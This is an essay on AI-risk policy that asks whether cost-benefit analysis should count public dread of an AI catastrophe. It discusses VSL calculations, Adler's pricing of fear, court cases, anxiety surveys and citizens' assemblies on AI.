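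A public that reacts this way to sharks could well demand an expensive AI rule after one alarming incident, whether or not the rule would help. Still, Zeckhauser and Sunstein concede that in any single case the precautions may have been sensible and the country just lucky. Their argument rests on a pattern across many cases, but they chose those cases because each looked like an overreaction, so the list can't show how often governments do too little.

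Probability neglect can also lead to too little protection. Sunstein describes experiments in which people treated risks below some threshold as zero and would pay little or nothing to insure against them. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 per trip. Ignoring such odds may be sensible for one person, but if 200 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, 400 of them are expected to die. People also pay much more to eliminate the last of a risk than for an equal reduction that leaves some of it. The imaginary AI rule lowers the chance of disaster without eliminating it, so frightened people might value it at less than its expected benefit.

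For both errors, Zeckhauser and Sunstein recommend that agencies weigh costs and benefits using their best estimates of the probabilities, and that the White House regulatory office check the results. They add that a reduction in public fear should count as a benefit but should not automatically outweigh other considerations.

### Which deaths are worse

A supporter of a dread premium can reply that people understand the odds well enough but think some deaths are worse than others. In *Bad Deaths*, Sunstein (1997) accepts that people will pay more to avoid deaths that are dreaded, uncontrollable, involuntary or unfairly distributed. But he argues that some of these judgments come from selective attention and confusion. Few causes of death are entirely uncontrollable or involuntary, and what matters is how much it costs to control them.

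Airline passengers can't fly the plane, but they can refuse to board it, and a driver hit by a drunk driver has no more control than they do. The dangers of flying and driving differ in how much people must give up to avoid them, not in kind. An AI catastrophe is among the harder dangers to avoid. Anyone can stop using chatbots without giving up much, but avoiding a pandemic that someone else designed with AI might mean living in isolation for months. Governments have good reason to act when individuals can't easily protect themselves, and that reason would be just as good if nobody felt any dread.

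Sunstein still thinks three kinds of bad death deserve special attention: those that impose high costs on people other than the victims, those preceded by unusual pain and suffering, and those that produce distributional inequity. An AI catastrophe might involve all three. An engineered pandemic could close schools and hospitals and kill its victims painfully, and the people who died might have gained little from the companies whose models made it possible.

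The first two fit easily into a calculation of expected harm, because economic disruption and pain are harms that analysts can estimate. The third, inequity, does not, because the expected number of deaths is the same whether the victims are shareholders in AI companies or people who have never used AI. An agency that wants to take unfairness into account therefore needs more than a total. Sunstein departs from the pure view by keeping inequity, but his reason has nothing to do with fear.

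### How much AI safety the ordinary calculation supports

The imaginary AI rule failed its cost-benefit test without a dread premium, but the disaster in that example killed 10,000 people. For disasters that could kill most or all of the population, the same arithmetic produces enormous sums, so the example doesn't show that ordinary analysis must undervalue catastrophes.

The economist Charles Jones begins with an expected-harm calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If people value their lives at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States, about $85,000. Since the payment protects decades of remaining life, Jones spreads it over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive. The result is 5% to 10% of income a year if the spending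 removed the entire risk.

Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to cut back economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts put the risk from AI at least as high, so similar spending might be worthwhile. Jones acknowledges that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount to lose. The comparison is also odd for opponents of counting dread, because fear drove part of the response to Covid-19, and they can't consistently treat public fear as a guide in that case and a problem in the case of AI.

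Jones's model replaces the comparison with a choice. A typical person has income y and divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk of extinction. The person chooses x to get the largest value of

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

Here u(c) is the well-being that consumption gives now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the well-being from the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. More spending lowers both c and δ. The best choice is the point at which another dollar for safety takes away as much well-being today as it adds by making survival likelier:

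u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

In Jones's baseline, the chance of extinction is 1% over a decade if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a person's remaining life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

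He gets 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5% or if a life is worth $5 million, 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation the size of the present population. He also runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

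These percentages are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 he started from. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. That lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million, or a quarter of the cost. The likely cause is mismatched units. Jones treats the decade as one period and appears to value a life at 180 years of consumption while counting the consumption given up over the decade as if the period lasted one year. With matching units, his baseline assumptions would imply no spending, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of survival. The results for his other assumptions have the same problem.

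The $100,000 figure does not depend on the model, and it still supports a good deal of AI regulation. An extinction risk of 1% per decade is about 0.1% a year, or 340,000 expected American deaths a year. A rule that costs $300 million a year breaks even if it prevents 30 of those deaths, or about 1/11,000 of the risk. With a dread premium of 50%, it would need to remove about 1/17,000. No analyst could tell those two effects apart, so the premium hardly matters if the risk is anywhere near 1% per decade.

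The key factor is how much safety each dollar buys, and Jones had no data on that. In his formula, the second billion dollars brings almost the same return as the first. Returns on real safety measures vary much more. Guarding a model against theft might prevent a great deal of harm at low cost, while a program that spent a tenth of GDP would soon have no useful measures left to fund.

### A case that ignores future generations

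Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It takes its main risk estimates for the next hundred years from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. An average American's risk of dying this way within ten years is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

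They then list measures such as vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps, each with deliberately cautious figures:

- A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which across 330 million people means 181,500 expected lives.
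- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation gave for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If all the benefit arrives after ten years and the analyst discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes by a wide margin. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher VSL and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. They also check the result with quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight years of life by health. At $100,000 per QALY, the cautious version is worth $412 billion and barely passes. At $50,000, a figure often used for medical treatments, the whole package would fail, though they believe many of its parts would still be worth funding.

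The calculation supports spending on pandemics more directly than spending on AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs, about $300 billion is for pandemic measures and only $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. But the AI spending is easy to justify because, with the same VSL and discount rate, it breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1.5 in 100,000, or roughly 1/700 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies.

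Shulman and Thornley could have calculated far larger benefits by counting the people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Longtermists, who give great moral importance to the long-run future, often argue that this loss is far greater than the deaths of people now alive. Shulman and Thornley reject the argument as a basis for government policy for two reasons. First, many people do not think it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, the argument would justify almost any sacrifice today for a minuscule reduction in the risk. A government that followed it might raise taxes and cut Social Security to build self-sufficient underground colonies, or pay scientists to abandon any technology with a slight chance of ending civilization, and voters would not keep that government in office.

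Cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it is based on what present citizens would pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley also expect it to reduce the risk of extinction by nearly as much, since the most effective measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further spending has steeply diminishing returns.

Shulman and Thornley would also let an agency count what citizens would pay to protect the distant future. An average of $5 a year per American would justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. But once analysts count payments for moral commitments, it's harder to explain why they should ignore what people would pay to avoid a dreaded death. Shulman and Thornley think it plausible that preventing a death from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic is worth more than preventing a traffic death, since dying that way is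 more unpleasant. They argue, though, that preventing catastrophes passes a cost-benefit test even without that premium.

### A probability nobody has measured

All of these calculations depend on the probability of an event that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley answer that near-misses, statistical models and trends in technology still provide evidence, and that the estimates need not be accurate as long as the true risk exceeds some low value. This is a good answer for cheap measures. If a rule breaks even by removing one part in 11,000 of a 1% risk, it would have to remove one part in 1,100 if the risk were 0.1%, and a regulator may find either reduction easy to believe.

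It works less well for the effect of a particular rule. When Shulman and Thornley justify the 0.1-point reduction, they ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit the evidence and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That explains the claim but isn't evidence for it. Their case for the pandemic measures has firmer support because it draws on a historical record, and AI has no comparable one. The world has had about one pandemic as bad as Covid-19 per century, and by one estimate Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost.

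Dread can also enter the calculation through the probability estimate. People judge events likelier when examples come easily to mind, and experts who often imagine AI takeover may judge it likelier for the same reason. Shulman and Thornley note that in one earlier survey, machine learning researchers' forecasts changed implausibly with small changes in wording. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe how analysts who choose a cautious figure at every step can end up with a probability far above their best estimate. An agency that uses that probability to calculate expected harm adds a dread premium without disclosing it.

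### From tiny risks to the loss of everyone

Jones takes a VSL drawn from risks of around 1 in 10,000, applies it to a risk of 1%, a hundred times larger, and gets a payment that exceeds a year's income. Because people have limited money, the amount they would pay must eventually rise more slowly than the risk does. For large risks, multiplying by the $10 million VSL therefore overstates what people can pay. At a risk of 50%, it would give $5 million, which few people could raise.

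This objection matters less for judging a single rule. Even if everyone faces a 1% risk from AI, a rule that cuts that risk by one part in 11,000 changes each person's risk by less than one in a million. Shulman and Thornley's whole package lowers each person's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000, only a few times the change that VSL studies typically examine. The objection is more serious for attempts like Jones's to calculate how much a country should spend in total.

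The other difficulty is that workers who accept a dangerous job for higher pay expect their families and everything else they care about to survive them. Their wages therefore can't be used to estimate what they would pay to prevent a disaster that also kills their children or leaves nobody alive. A defender of expected harm can answer that counting the missing losses would only make prevention more valuable, so the ordinary VSL is a minimum, and it already justifies cheap AI safety measures. But a minimum can't show whether expensive measures that fail at the ordinary VSL are worthwhile. To judge those, officials would have to value the loss of a whole society, which they can't do by adding up what individuals accept for small risks to themselves.

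## The view that fear is itself a harm to be priced

Officials may have no good way to value the loss of a whole society, but the fear of losing it is easier to study because people feel it now and can tell an interviewer how it affects their sleep and work. In *Fear Assessment*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2004) argues that agencies should treat fear as they treat headaches and coughs, by estimating how much of it a rule would prevent, putting a price on it, and adding the result to the rule's benefits.

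Adler starts from the idea that cost-benefit analysis is meant to measure how policies affect people's well-being, with money serving only as the unit. He argues that fear lowers well-being on every main theory of what well-being is. If well-being depends on how pleasant people's experiences are, fear lowers it because fear is unpleasant. If it depends on people getting what they want, almost everyone wants not to be afraid. Other philosophers think some things are good for people whatever they feel or want, and most of them would include peace of mind. An analysis that leaves out fear is therefore incomplete, just as it would be if it left out physical injuries.

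Adler would count fear whether or not it is reasonable, because a family that lies awake over a harmless chemical in its well loses as much sleep as a family whose well is poisoned. Suppose the first family would pay $1,000 to have the chemical removed because they wrongly believe it will give them cancer. Most of that payment is for avoiding a cancer that was never coming, so it is a poor measure of what removal is worth to them, but their lost sleep is still real. Sunstein's evidence that frightened people ignore probabilities is therefore no objection to Adler's view, because the agency still takes its probabilities from experts and needs to learn from the public only how much they are suffering.

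For this reason Adler calls his argument technocratic rather than democratic. A democratic argument would have officials regulate AI before road safety if voters wanted that. Under Adler's approach, officials measure voters' distress and weigh it against everything else, and they may well decide that the rule isn't worth it. A few thousand people who can't sleep could count for more than millions who are slightly uneasy, and a majority's demand for a rule would add nothing to its benefits.

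### What a day of worry cost in the gloves rule

Adler had a real example in the stricter limits on holes and tears in medical gloves that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed in 2003. Defective gloves can let through HIV and hepatitis B, though rarely, and the agency expected the rule to prevent about seven infections with each virus over ten years. Far more often, a nurse notices a tear and has a blood test that turns out negative. The agency expected the rule to prevent about 96,000 of these unnecessary tests in its first year, each of which involves a day of waiting for the result.

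The FDA priced that day in *Medical Devices; Patient Examination and Surgeons' Gloves; Test Procedures and Acceptance Criteria* (2003), the notice that proposed the rule. Analysts started with a value of a statistical life of $5 million and spread it over the remaining healthy years of a 35-year-old man, which gave $373,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Dividing by 365 gave $1,022 for a day in full health.

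They then estimated how much of the day's well-being the worry destroys. According to one scale, symptoms such as depression, crying and poor concentration can lower a person's well-being by as much as 8%. According to research on stressful events, worry about one's health supplies about a sixth of what it takes to set off a major stressful episode. A sixth of 8% is about 1.3%, and the agency used that figure:

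cost of one day of worry = $1,022 × 0.013 ≈ $13

Adding the $76 cost of the test made avoiding one worth $89. Over a year the rule's benefits came to $12.3 million, of which $8.2 million was for the cost of tests, $2.7 million for infections and $1.4 million for anxiety. The expected cost was $5.2 million, so the rule would have passed easily without counting anxiety. The FDA's final rule (2006) still counted anxiety, and total benefits had grown to about $15 million a year against costs of $6.6 million. By then the agency was using a different discount rate, which lowered its value for a healthy year to $213,000. At that rate, the same day of worry is valued at about $8.

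The $13 is a rough figure. The 8% measures how bad a set of symptoms is, while the one-sixth measures how much one kind of worry contributes to a breakdown, and there is no obvious reason to multiply them. The agency also assumed that the worry ends with the test result, usually within 24 hours, although a nurse exposed to HIV may need further tests and worry for weeks. And it counted only people who took a test, leaving out those who noticed a tear and worried but did nothing about it. Still, none of these problems justifies leaving fear out, which in effect sets its cost at zero.

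Most agencies leave fear out of their cost-benefit analyses. Adler looked at 48 major rules and found only one in which the agency had priced it. In the arsenic rule for drinking water, the EPA listed customers' peace of mind as a benefit but gave no figure for it. The EPA put the rule's cost at roughly $200 million a year and the benefits it could price at between about $140 million and $200 million. The rule affected the water of about 13 million people, so if knowing that their water was safer was worth $5 a year to each of them, the benefits would have covered the cost even at the low end of the range.

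### Pricing fear separately from death

Adler would price deaths and fear separately, counting deaths at the experts' estimate of the risk and fear by how many people feel it and for how long. The number of deaths depends on how dangerous a hazard is, while the amount of fear depends on how dangerous people think it is. If an agency instead asked people what they would pay to remove the hazard, their answers would mix the value of staying alive with the value of not being afraid.

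His unit is the fear-day, modeled on the headache-days and cough-days that agencies already count when they assess air pollution. Analysts predict how many fear-days a rule would prevent and multiply by a standard price:

benefit = people affected × fear-days avoided per person × price of a fear-day

Suppose that cleaning up a waste site would spare each of 10,000 neighbors five days of fear a year, and that people would pay $20 to avoid such a day. The relief is worth $1 million a year, even if the waste was never going to hurt anyone.

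To price fear, Adler prefers contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people what they would pay. Market prices are less useful here because they don't separate the effect of fear from that of other concerns. A house near a waste site, for example, may sell for less because buyers are afraid, expect to get sick or dislike the smell.

Surveys have a poor record with small risks, as the students' answers about arsenic showed. A question about a day of fear avoids that problem because it involves no probability. People can answer it from their own experience of fear, which they can't do for a one-in-a-million chance of dying. But people asked about a day spent fearing cancer may still include the cancer in their answer, so the interviewer has to make clear that the danger stays the same.

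Predicting the number of fear-days is probably harder than pricing one. The agency has to know how afraid people are without the rule, how afraid they would be with it, and how long the difference would last.

### Three Mile Island in the Supreme Court

American courts had to consider fear as a harm long before Adler wrote. In 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refueling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep the undamaged reactor closed until officials decided whether it could run safely. People Against Nuclear Energy, a local residents' association, argued that restarting it would cause people nearby severe psychological harm and damage the surrounding communities. The commission declined to hear evidence on this, and the association sued under the National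 Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their actions.

In *People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC* (1982), the D.C. Circuit sided with residents near Three Mile Island, holding that the National Environmental Policy Act gives psychological health the same recognition as other aspects of health. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision a year later.

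In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court read the National Environmental Policy Act as covering only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had considered the low-level radiation and warm water that restarting the reactor at Three Mile Island would release, as well as the risk of an accident. But nearby residents' distress came from their perception of that risk, and the justices thought this made the causal chain from the reactor to the harm too long, however serious the harm was.

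Adler points to two practical worries behind the decision. The justices feared that agencies would have to spend scarce money and staff on psychiatric expertise that had little to do with their main work. They also doubted that agencies could tell real psychological damage from claims that only expressed opposition to a policy. That doubt was understandable, because the residents' association opposed any further operation of either reactor.

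The ruling settled only what one statute requires. It did not stop agencies from counting fear, as the FDA did twenty years later. A standard price for a fear-day would reduce the expense of counting fear, and an agency could skip the exercise when fear is unlikely to change the result. Doubt about whether people report their fear sincerely is harder to answer. Researchers can ask about sleep and concentration instead of opinions on nuclear power, and they can compare a frightened town with a similar one farther away, but no such comparison town exists for AI.

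### Anxiety about AI

Applying Adler's formula to AI requires knowing how many people are afraid, how long their fear lasts, and how much of it a rule would remove, and polls rarely provide this information. About half of American adults feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but someone who tells a pollster so may not think about it again for months and, by Adler's measure, may have suffered no harm.

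Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, came closer to measuring fear itself. The researchers, from Sakarya University in Türkiye, surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024. Participants rated their agreement with 63 statements, which formed nine scales, including general anxiety about AI, fear of losing one's job, fear of surveillance and misuse, and fear that machines will revolt against people.

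Age made no significant difference to people's answers, and gender made only a small one. People who used AI scored slightly higher on general anxiety than people who did not. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether using AI makes people anxious or something else explains the gap. But it doesn't support the hope that the fear will fade as people get used to the technology.

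General anxiety was highest among people who feared surveillance and misuse and among those who thought society was overlooking AI's risks. It was lower among people who felt competent with technology or curious about AI. But Uğur and Dursun left fear of a machine revolt out of this part of the analysis, so their results do not show how much of the general anxiety comes from fear of catastrophe.

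Their scores can't be turned into fear-days. Someone who strongly agrees that AI is frightening may have lost sleep for a month or only shuddered briefly while filling in the questionnaire. They also recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and community settings, so the sample may not match any national population. An agency would need a different study, one that asks people how often in the past month worry about AI kept them awake or distracted them from work, and what they were worried about.

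The AI case differs from the glove case most in how long the fear might last. The nurse's worry begins when a glove tears and ends with a test result. No test can end the fear of an AI catastrophe, so it might go on for years, though probably at a low level for most people. If it does, even a small daily loss of well-being could add up to a large total, which would depend heavily on whether a passing thought counts as a fear-day.

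It is also unclear whether a rule would calm anyone. The FDA could expect less worry because better gloves tear less often, and a nurse whose glove doesn't tear is spared the worry even if she has never heard of the rule. The hypothetical AI rule would make a rare disaster rarer, which nobody would notice, so it could calm only people who had heard of it and believed it worked. Many anxious people may instead be worried about their jobs, which a rule against the theft of AI models would not protect. A rule might reduce public anxiety more if it prevented the smaller incidents that make the news, because it would then remove events that cause fear, as the glove rule did.

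The finding about neglected risks gives some reason for optimism. If people are anxious partly because they think nobody is dealing with the dangers, a visible rule could ease their anxiety even if they never learn what it does, though this is a guess based on a correlation.

Frightened people also change their behavior, which can cost money long after the event. *Behavioral economic consequences of disasters* (Rose, 2022) proposes a way to include such losses in cost-benefit analysis, since a toxic spill or terrorist attack also frightens people who were not hurt but think they might be next. After an AI disaster, people might avoid hospitals or banks that rely on similar systems. An agency would multiply this loss by the probability of the disaster, which it would not do for anxiety people already feel.

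### Objections to pricing fear

The most common objection is that if people fear something harmless, the government should tell them so, which is cheaper than regulating. Adler accepts this and thinks it supports his view, because officials can't tell whether a leaflet is more cost-effective than a rule unless they count the fear each would relieve. An agency that prices fear should therefore consider an information campaign among its options. Uğur and Dursun recommend teaching people about AI and communicating openly about its effects, which fits their finding that people who feel competent are less anxious.

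Information may not reduce the fear of AI catastrophe. Officials can't honestly tell the public that the danger is negligible when many experts think otherwise, and people who learn more may become more afraid. Adler's view also has an awkward consequence, since a reassuring falsehood would relieve as much fear as the truth, at least until people found out, and so would an impressive-looking rule that did nothing. To avoid this, an agency would need a commitment to honesty that the cost-benefit calculation doesn't supply.

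Another objection is that pricing fear rewards people for spreading it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that headlines about AI catastrophe make readers more afraid of it, so a group that wanted a strict rule could raise the rule's measured benefits by buying advertisements. This is a serious problem for a view on which only well-being matters, because counting fear could produce more of it. An agency could limit the damage by measuring fear before it announces a rule, or by refusing to count fear that a campaign had stirred up. The second option would require the agency to distinguish scaremongering from fair warnings, which is difficult with AI because some of the people issuing the warnings are leading researchers.

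Fear may also be counted twice. The extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs may partly compensate them for worry, in which case the VSL already includes some fear. If a tenth of a $10 million VSL reflects worry, counting fear separately overstates a rule's benefits by at most $1 million for each expected death it prevents, or $20 million a year for the imaginary AI rule. The error could be much larger if the VSL included a dread premium, so Adler's separate pricing works best with a VSL estimated from ordinary risks.

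Finally, a rule may itself alarm people. Someone who had never thought about AI and pathogens might start to worry after hearing that the government now requires companies to test for the danger. On Adler's approach, the agency subtracts this fear from the benefits, and the total could be negative. The imaginary rule might raise anxiety in its first year, when the news is full of it, and lower it later. Officials could measure the early effect by describing the rule to some people and not to others, much as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines, and comparing how anxious the two groups were a day and a month later.

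## The view that dread shows what the public values

Adler would have an agency count people's distress over AI without asking why they feel it. Other writers think the reasons matter most. They say people who dread a technology are often objecting to something real about it, such as being exposed to it without being asked, and that a count of expected deaths leaves this objection out.

### Two ideas of risk

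In the late 1980s the EPA compared its experts' ranking of environmental health risks with the public's. People put radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents among their top five concerns, while the experts did not rank them at all. People were least worried about indoor radon and indoor air pollution, which the experts considered serious.

The public's judgments of risk may reflect its values, not just mistakes about the facts. Paul Slovic makes this argument in papers that Sunstein (2001) reviews in *The Laws of Fear*, and Ackerman and Heinzerling drew on it. Slovic holds that consent, control, fairness and any threat to future generations are part of what people mean by "risk". He speaks of "rival rationalities" and thinks experts and the public should respect each other's intelligence.

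Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar argument in 1994 at Stephen Breyer's confirmation hearings. Breyer had written a book proposing that a body of specialists set priorities among risks. Biden said that Americans have no doubt that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactors do, but they fear reactors more. He thought it elitist to presume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their minds.

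The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argues in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that scientists can estimate how likely a reactor is to leak, but that whether people should have to live with that likelihood is an ethical question, which training in physics doesn't qualify anyone to answer for others. She thinks the people who bear a risk should have a say in accepting it and a right to full compensation if it harms them. She therefore objects to the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law that limits what nuclear companies owe after an accident.

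Elizabeth Anderson, also a philosopher, questions the wage data behind the value of a statistical life (VSL). In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that a parent may take a dangerous job out of duty to a family, so the wage doesn't show how much the parent values staying alive. Workers and consumers also have to choose among the options available to them, while citizens can argue about which options there should be, and may decide that nobody should have to trade safety for a paycheck.

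### Emotion as a kind of judgment

Even if consent and fairness matter a great deal, dread could be a bad guide to them. Sabine Roeser, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) that people notice what is wrong with a risk partly through their emotions, such as sympathy for families living beside a chemical plant or indignation at a company that hid a leak. Someone who felt nothing might know the same facts without seeing why they mattered. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, and she proposes that people reflect on them and let sympathy for others correct purely selfish fear.

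The legal scholar Dan Kahan offers a testable version of this idea in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008). He attributes to Sunstein and others the usual view that fear is a shortcut for people who lack the time or information to think a risk through. Kahan argues instead that fear is how people recognize which position fits the values they live by. For example, people with egalitarian values tend to worry about industrial hazards, while individualists worry more that gun control will leave them defenseless.

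If fear were only a shortcut, it should matter less as people learn more. Kahan, Slovic and three colleagues tested this with nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. About 80% of their participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet almost 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings about nanotechnology influenced opinions more among participants who already knew something about it and among those the researchers gave information to first.

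Kahan does not call the experiment conclusive. People who know more may have firmer feelings, which they then use to sort the evidence. Still, if AI is like nanotechnology, officials shouldn't expect explaining AI properly to make dread of it disappear, whether or not the dread is justified.

### Deciding instead of pricing

An agency can try to put a dollar value on these objections. In a side calculation for its arsenic rule, the EPA added 7% to the value of reducing the risk because people had not chosen the exposure and could not control it. The same adjustment would raise the benefits of the imaginary AI rule from $200 million a year to $214 million, or to about $229 million if the agency applied it once for consent and again for control. The rule would still cost more than that, at $300 million.

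A larger percentage would fix that but would not answer the objection. Someone who resents being put at risk without being asked wants a say in the decision, or at least a claim against whoever made it, rather than a 7% higher value on her death. Holders of this view therefore focus mostly on procedure. They want the government to let the people at risk deliberate, to seek their consent where it can, and to make companies liable for the harm they do. Officials would still see the cost-benefit analysis but would not treat it as decisive.

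### Four objections to AI

Consent is the hardest of these demands to meet for AI. A town can vote on whether to host a nuclear plant, but a developer in one state may put people in every country at risk. The nearest substitute is a decision by a body that represents them, such as a legislature. Some evidence that people want this comes from a poll reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold 2026), in which half of voters also thought AI was moving too fast.

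Another objection is that a few companies make the decisions. Suppose two versions of the AI rule would prevent the same number of deaths, but one lets companies judge whether their own models are safe and the other gives that job to an independent body. An ordinary analysis would favor the cheaper version, but most Americans apparently would not. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults polled supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Only 9% thought industry-drafted rules were meant mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they were meant mainly to benefit the companies.

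Some of those people probably expect independent reviewers to catch more dangers, which an analyst can count as lower expected harm. Others may object to a handful of executives deciding for everyone, even if the executives decide well. The poll doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and only the second falls outside an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Risks and benefits also fall on different people. The natural remedy is liability, which makes those who profit pay for the damage. But at $10 million a death, a company whose disaster killed 10,000 people would owe $100 billion, which might bankrupt it before most families received anything. Lawmakers could require insurance, but insurers would probably cap their coverage, and no one could bring a claim after a disaster that killed everyone.

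Dread can also reflect a concern about losses nobody can undo. Kahan points out that some people oppose nuclear power because they think leaving the waste to later generations reflects badly on a society. Telling them that future engineers will probably find a solution doesn't answer that objection. With AI, the comparable worry is that people might lose the ability to correct a mistake. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't recall the copies. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Fewer might want one if they had to give something up for it. An agency could still take the worry seriously without putting a dollar value on it, by preferring rules that keep releases reversible.

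### What people chose when they deliberated

People answer polls before they have thought much about the question, so holders of this view should put more trust in exercises that give participants time and information. In November 2025 EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those volunteered for all four days. The organizers then chose the final group in a draw weighted by age, sex, education and politics.

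Of the 734, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 81% were that concerned about malicious uses such as hacking. The assembly's participants proposed more ordinary measures, including a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent audit body and a task force on cybercrime. None of the proposals mentioned pandemics or loss of control.

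Yet participants insisted on consent and control. In the preamble to their proposals, they asked that everyone remain free not to use AI and that the authorities limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. They called AI a "good servant, bad master". They also left with a more favorable view of AI than they had at the start. People can evidently hold the values that Slovic describes without much dread, so an agency might learn more by asking about those values directly than by measuring dread.

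The evidence comes from only forty people, and one of EPFL's own professors gave the main introduction to AI, although participants rated the organizers as highly neutral. The opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs, so participants who had spent a day on engineered pandemics might have written a different list.

Other exercises were also mostly about everyday AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 in which 202 Americans discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about work, health care and housing. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes an event that 99 people attended for a day in spring 2026. Participants were concerned with who would benefit and, according to the university, wanted a law requiring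 private companies to show a public benefit before they could use Scottish health service data.

Members of Project Save the World, which runs public inquiries into global issues, spent five weeks on the risks of AI. The first item in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) was to stop data centers from using up water and energy that communities need. The participants had signed up for the inquiry, though, so their views can't be taken as the public's.

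Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want an assembly to take on the larger question. It would represent all of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that companies and countries would slow down if they trusted their rivals to do the same, and that evaluators can't create that trust when the companies engage them and set the risk limits they use.

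### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein doubts that Slovic found a rival rationality. Slovic's participants did not bring up consent or fairness themselves but rated hazards on scales the researchers supplied, and people who think a hazard kills a great many may rate it badly on every other scale too. In one list of 90 hazards, smoking ranked 9th and marijuana 85th. Smoking is no less voluntary than marijuana, so people more likely ranked it higher because they thought it killed far more of its users.

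In Slovic's own studies, people also misjudged death tolls, overestimating deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide and underestimating deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. Biden may have been right about coal dust, but these results give little reason to assume that people know how many deaths a hazard causes and fear it for other reasons.

Sunstein borrows another explanation from the social scientist Howard Margolis, who thinks experts see both the risks and the benefits of a technology while frightened people see only the risks. New York parents demanded that the city remove asbestos from schools, although experts thought the danger was small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents changed their minds. If principles about consent had driven their fear, the closures should not have ended it so easily.

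He concludes that regulators should respond to "people's values, not to their errors". He would still give some risks special attention, such as those that fall mainly on children, as long as the concern holds up on reflection. He thinks a good technocrat could accept this.

He is also wary of public participation. Like-minded people who discuss a danger tend to become more extreme, and discussing a small risk can raise alarm even when most of what is said is reassuring. The Swiss assembly went the other way, perhaps because its members started out divided and spent much of their time on subjects other than danger.

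### Telling values from errors

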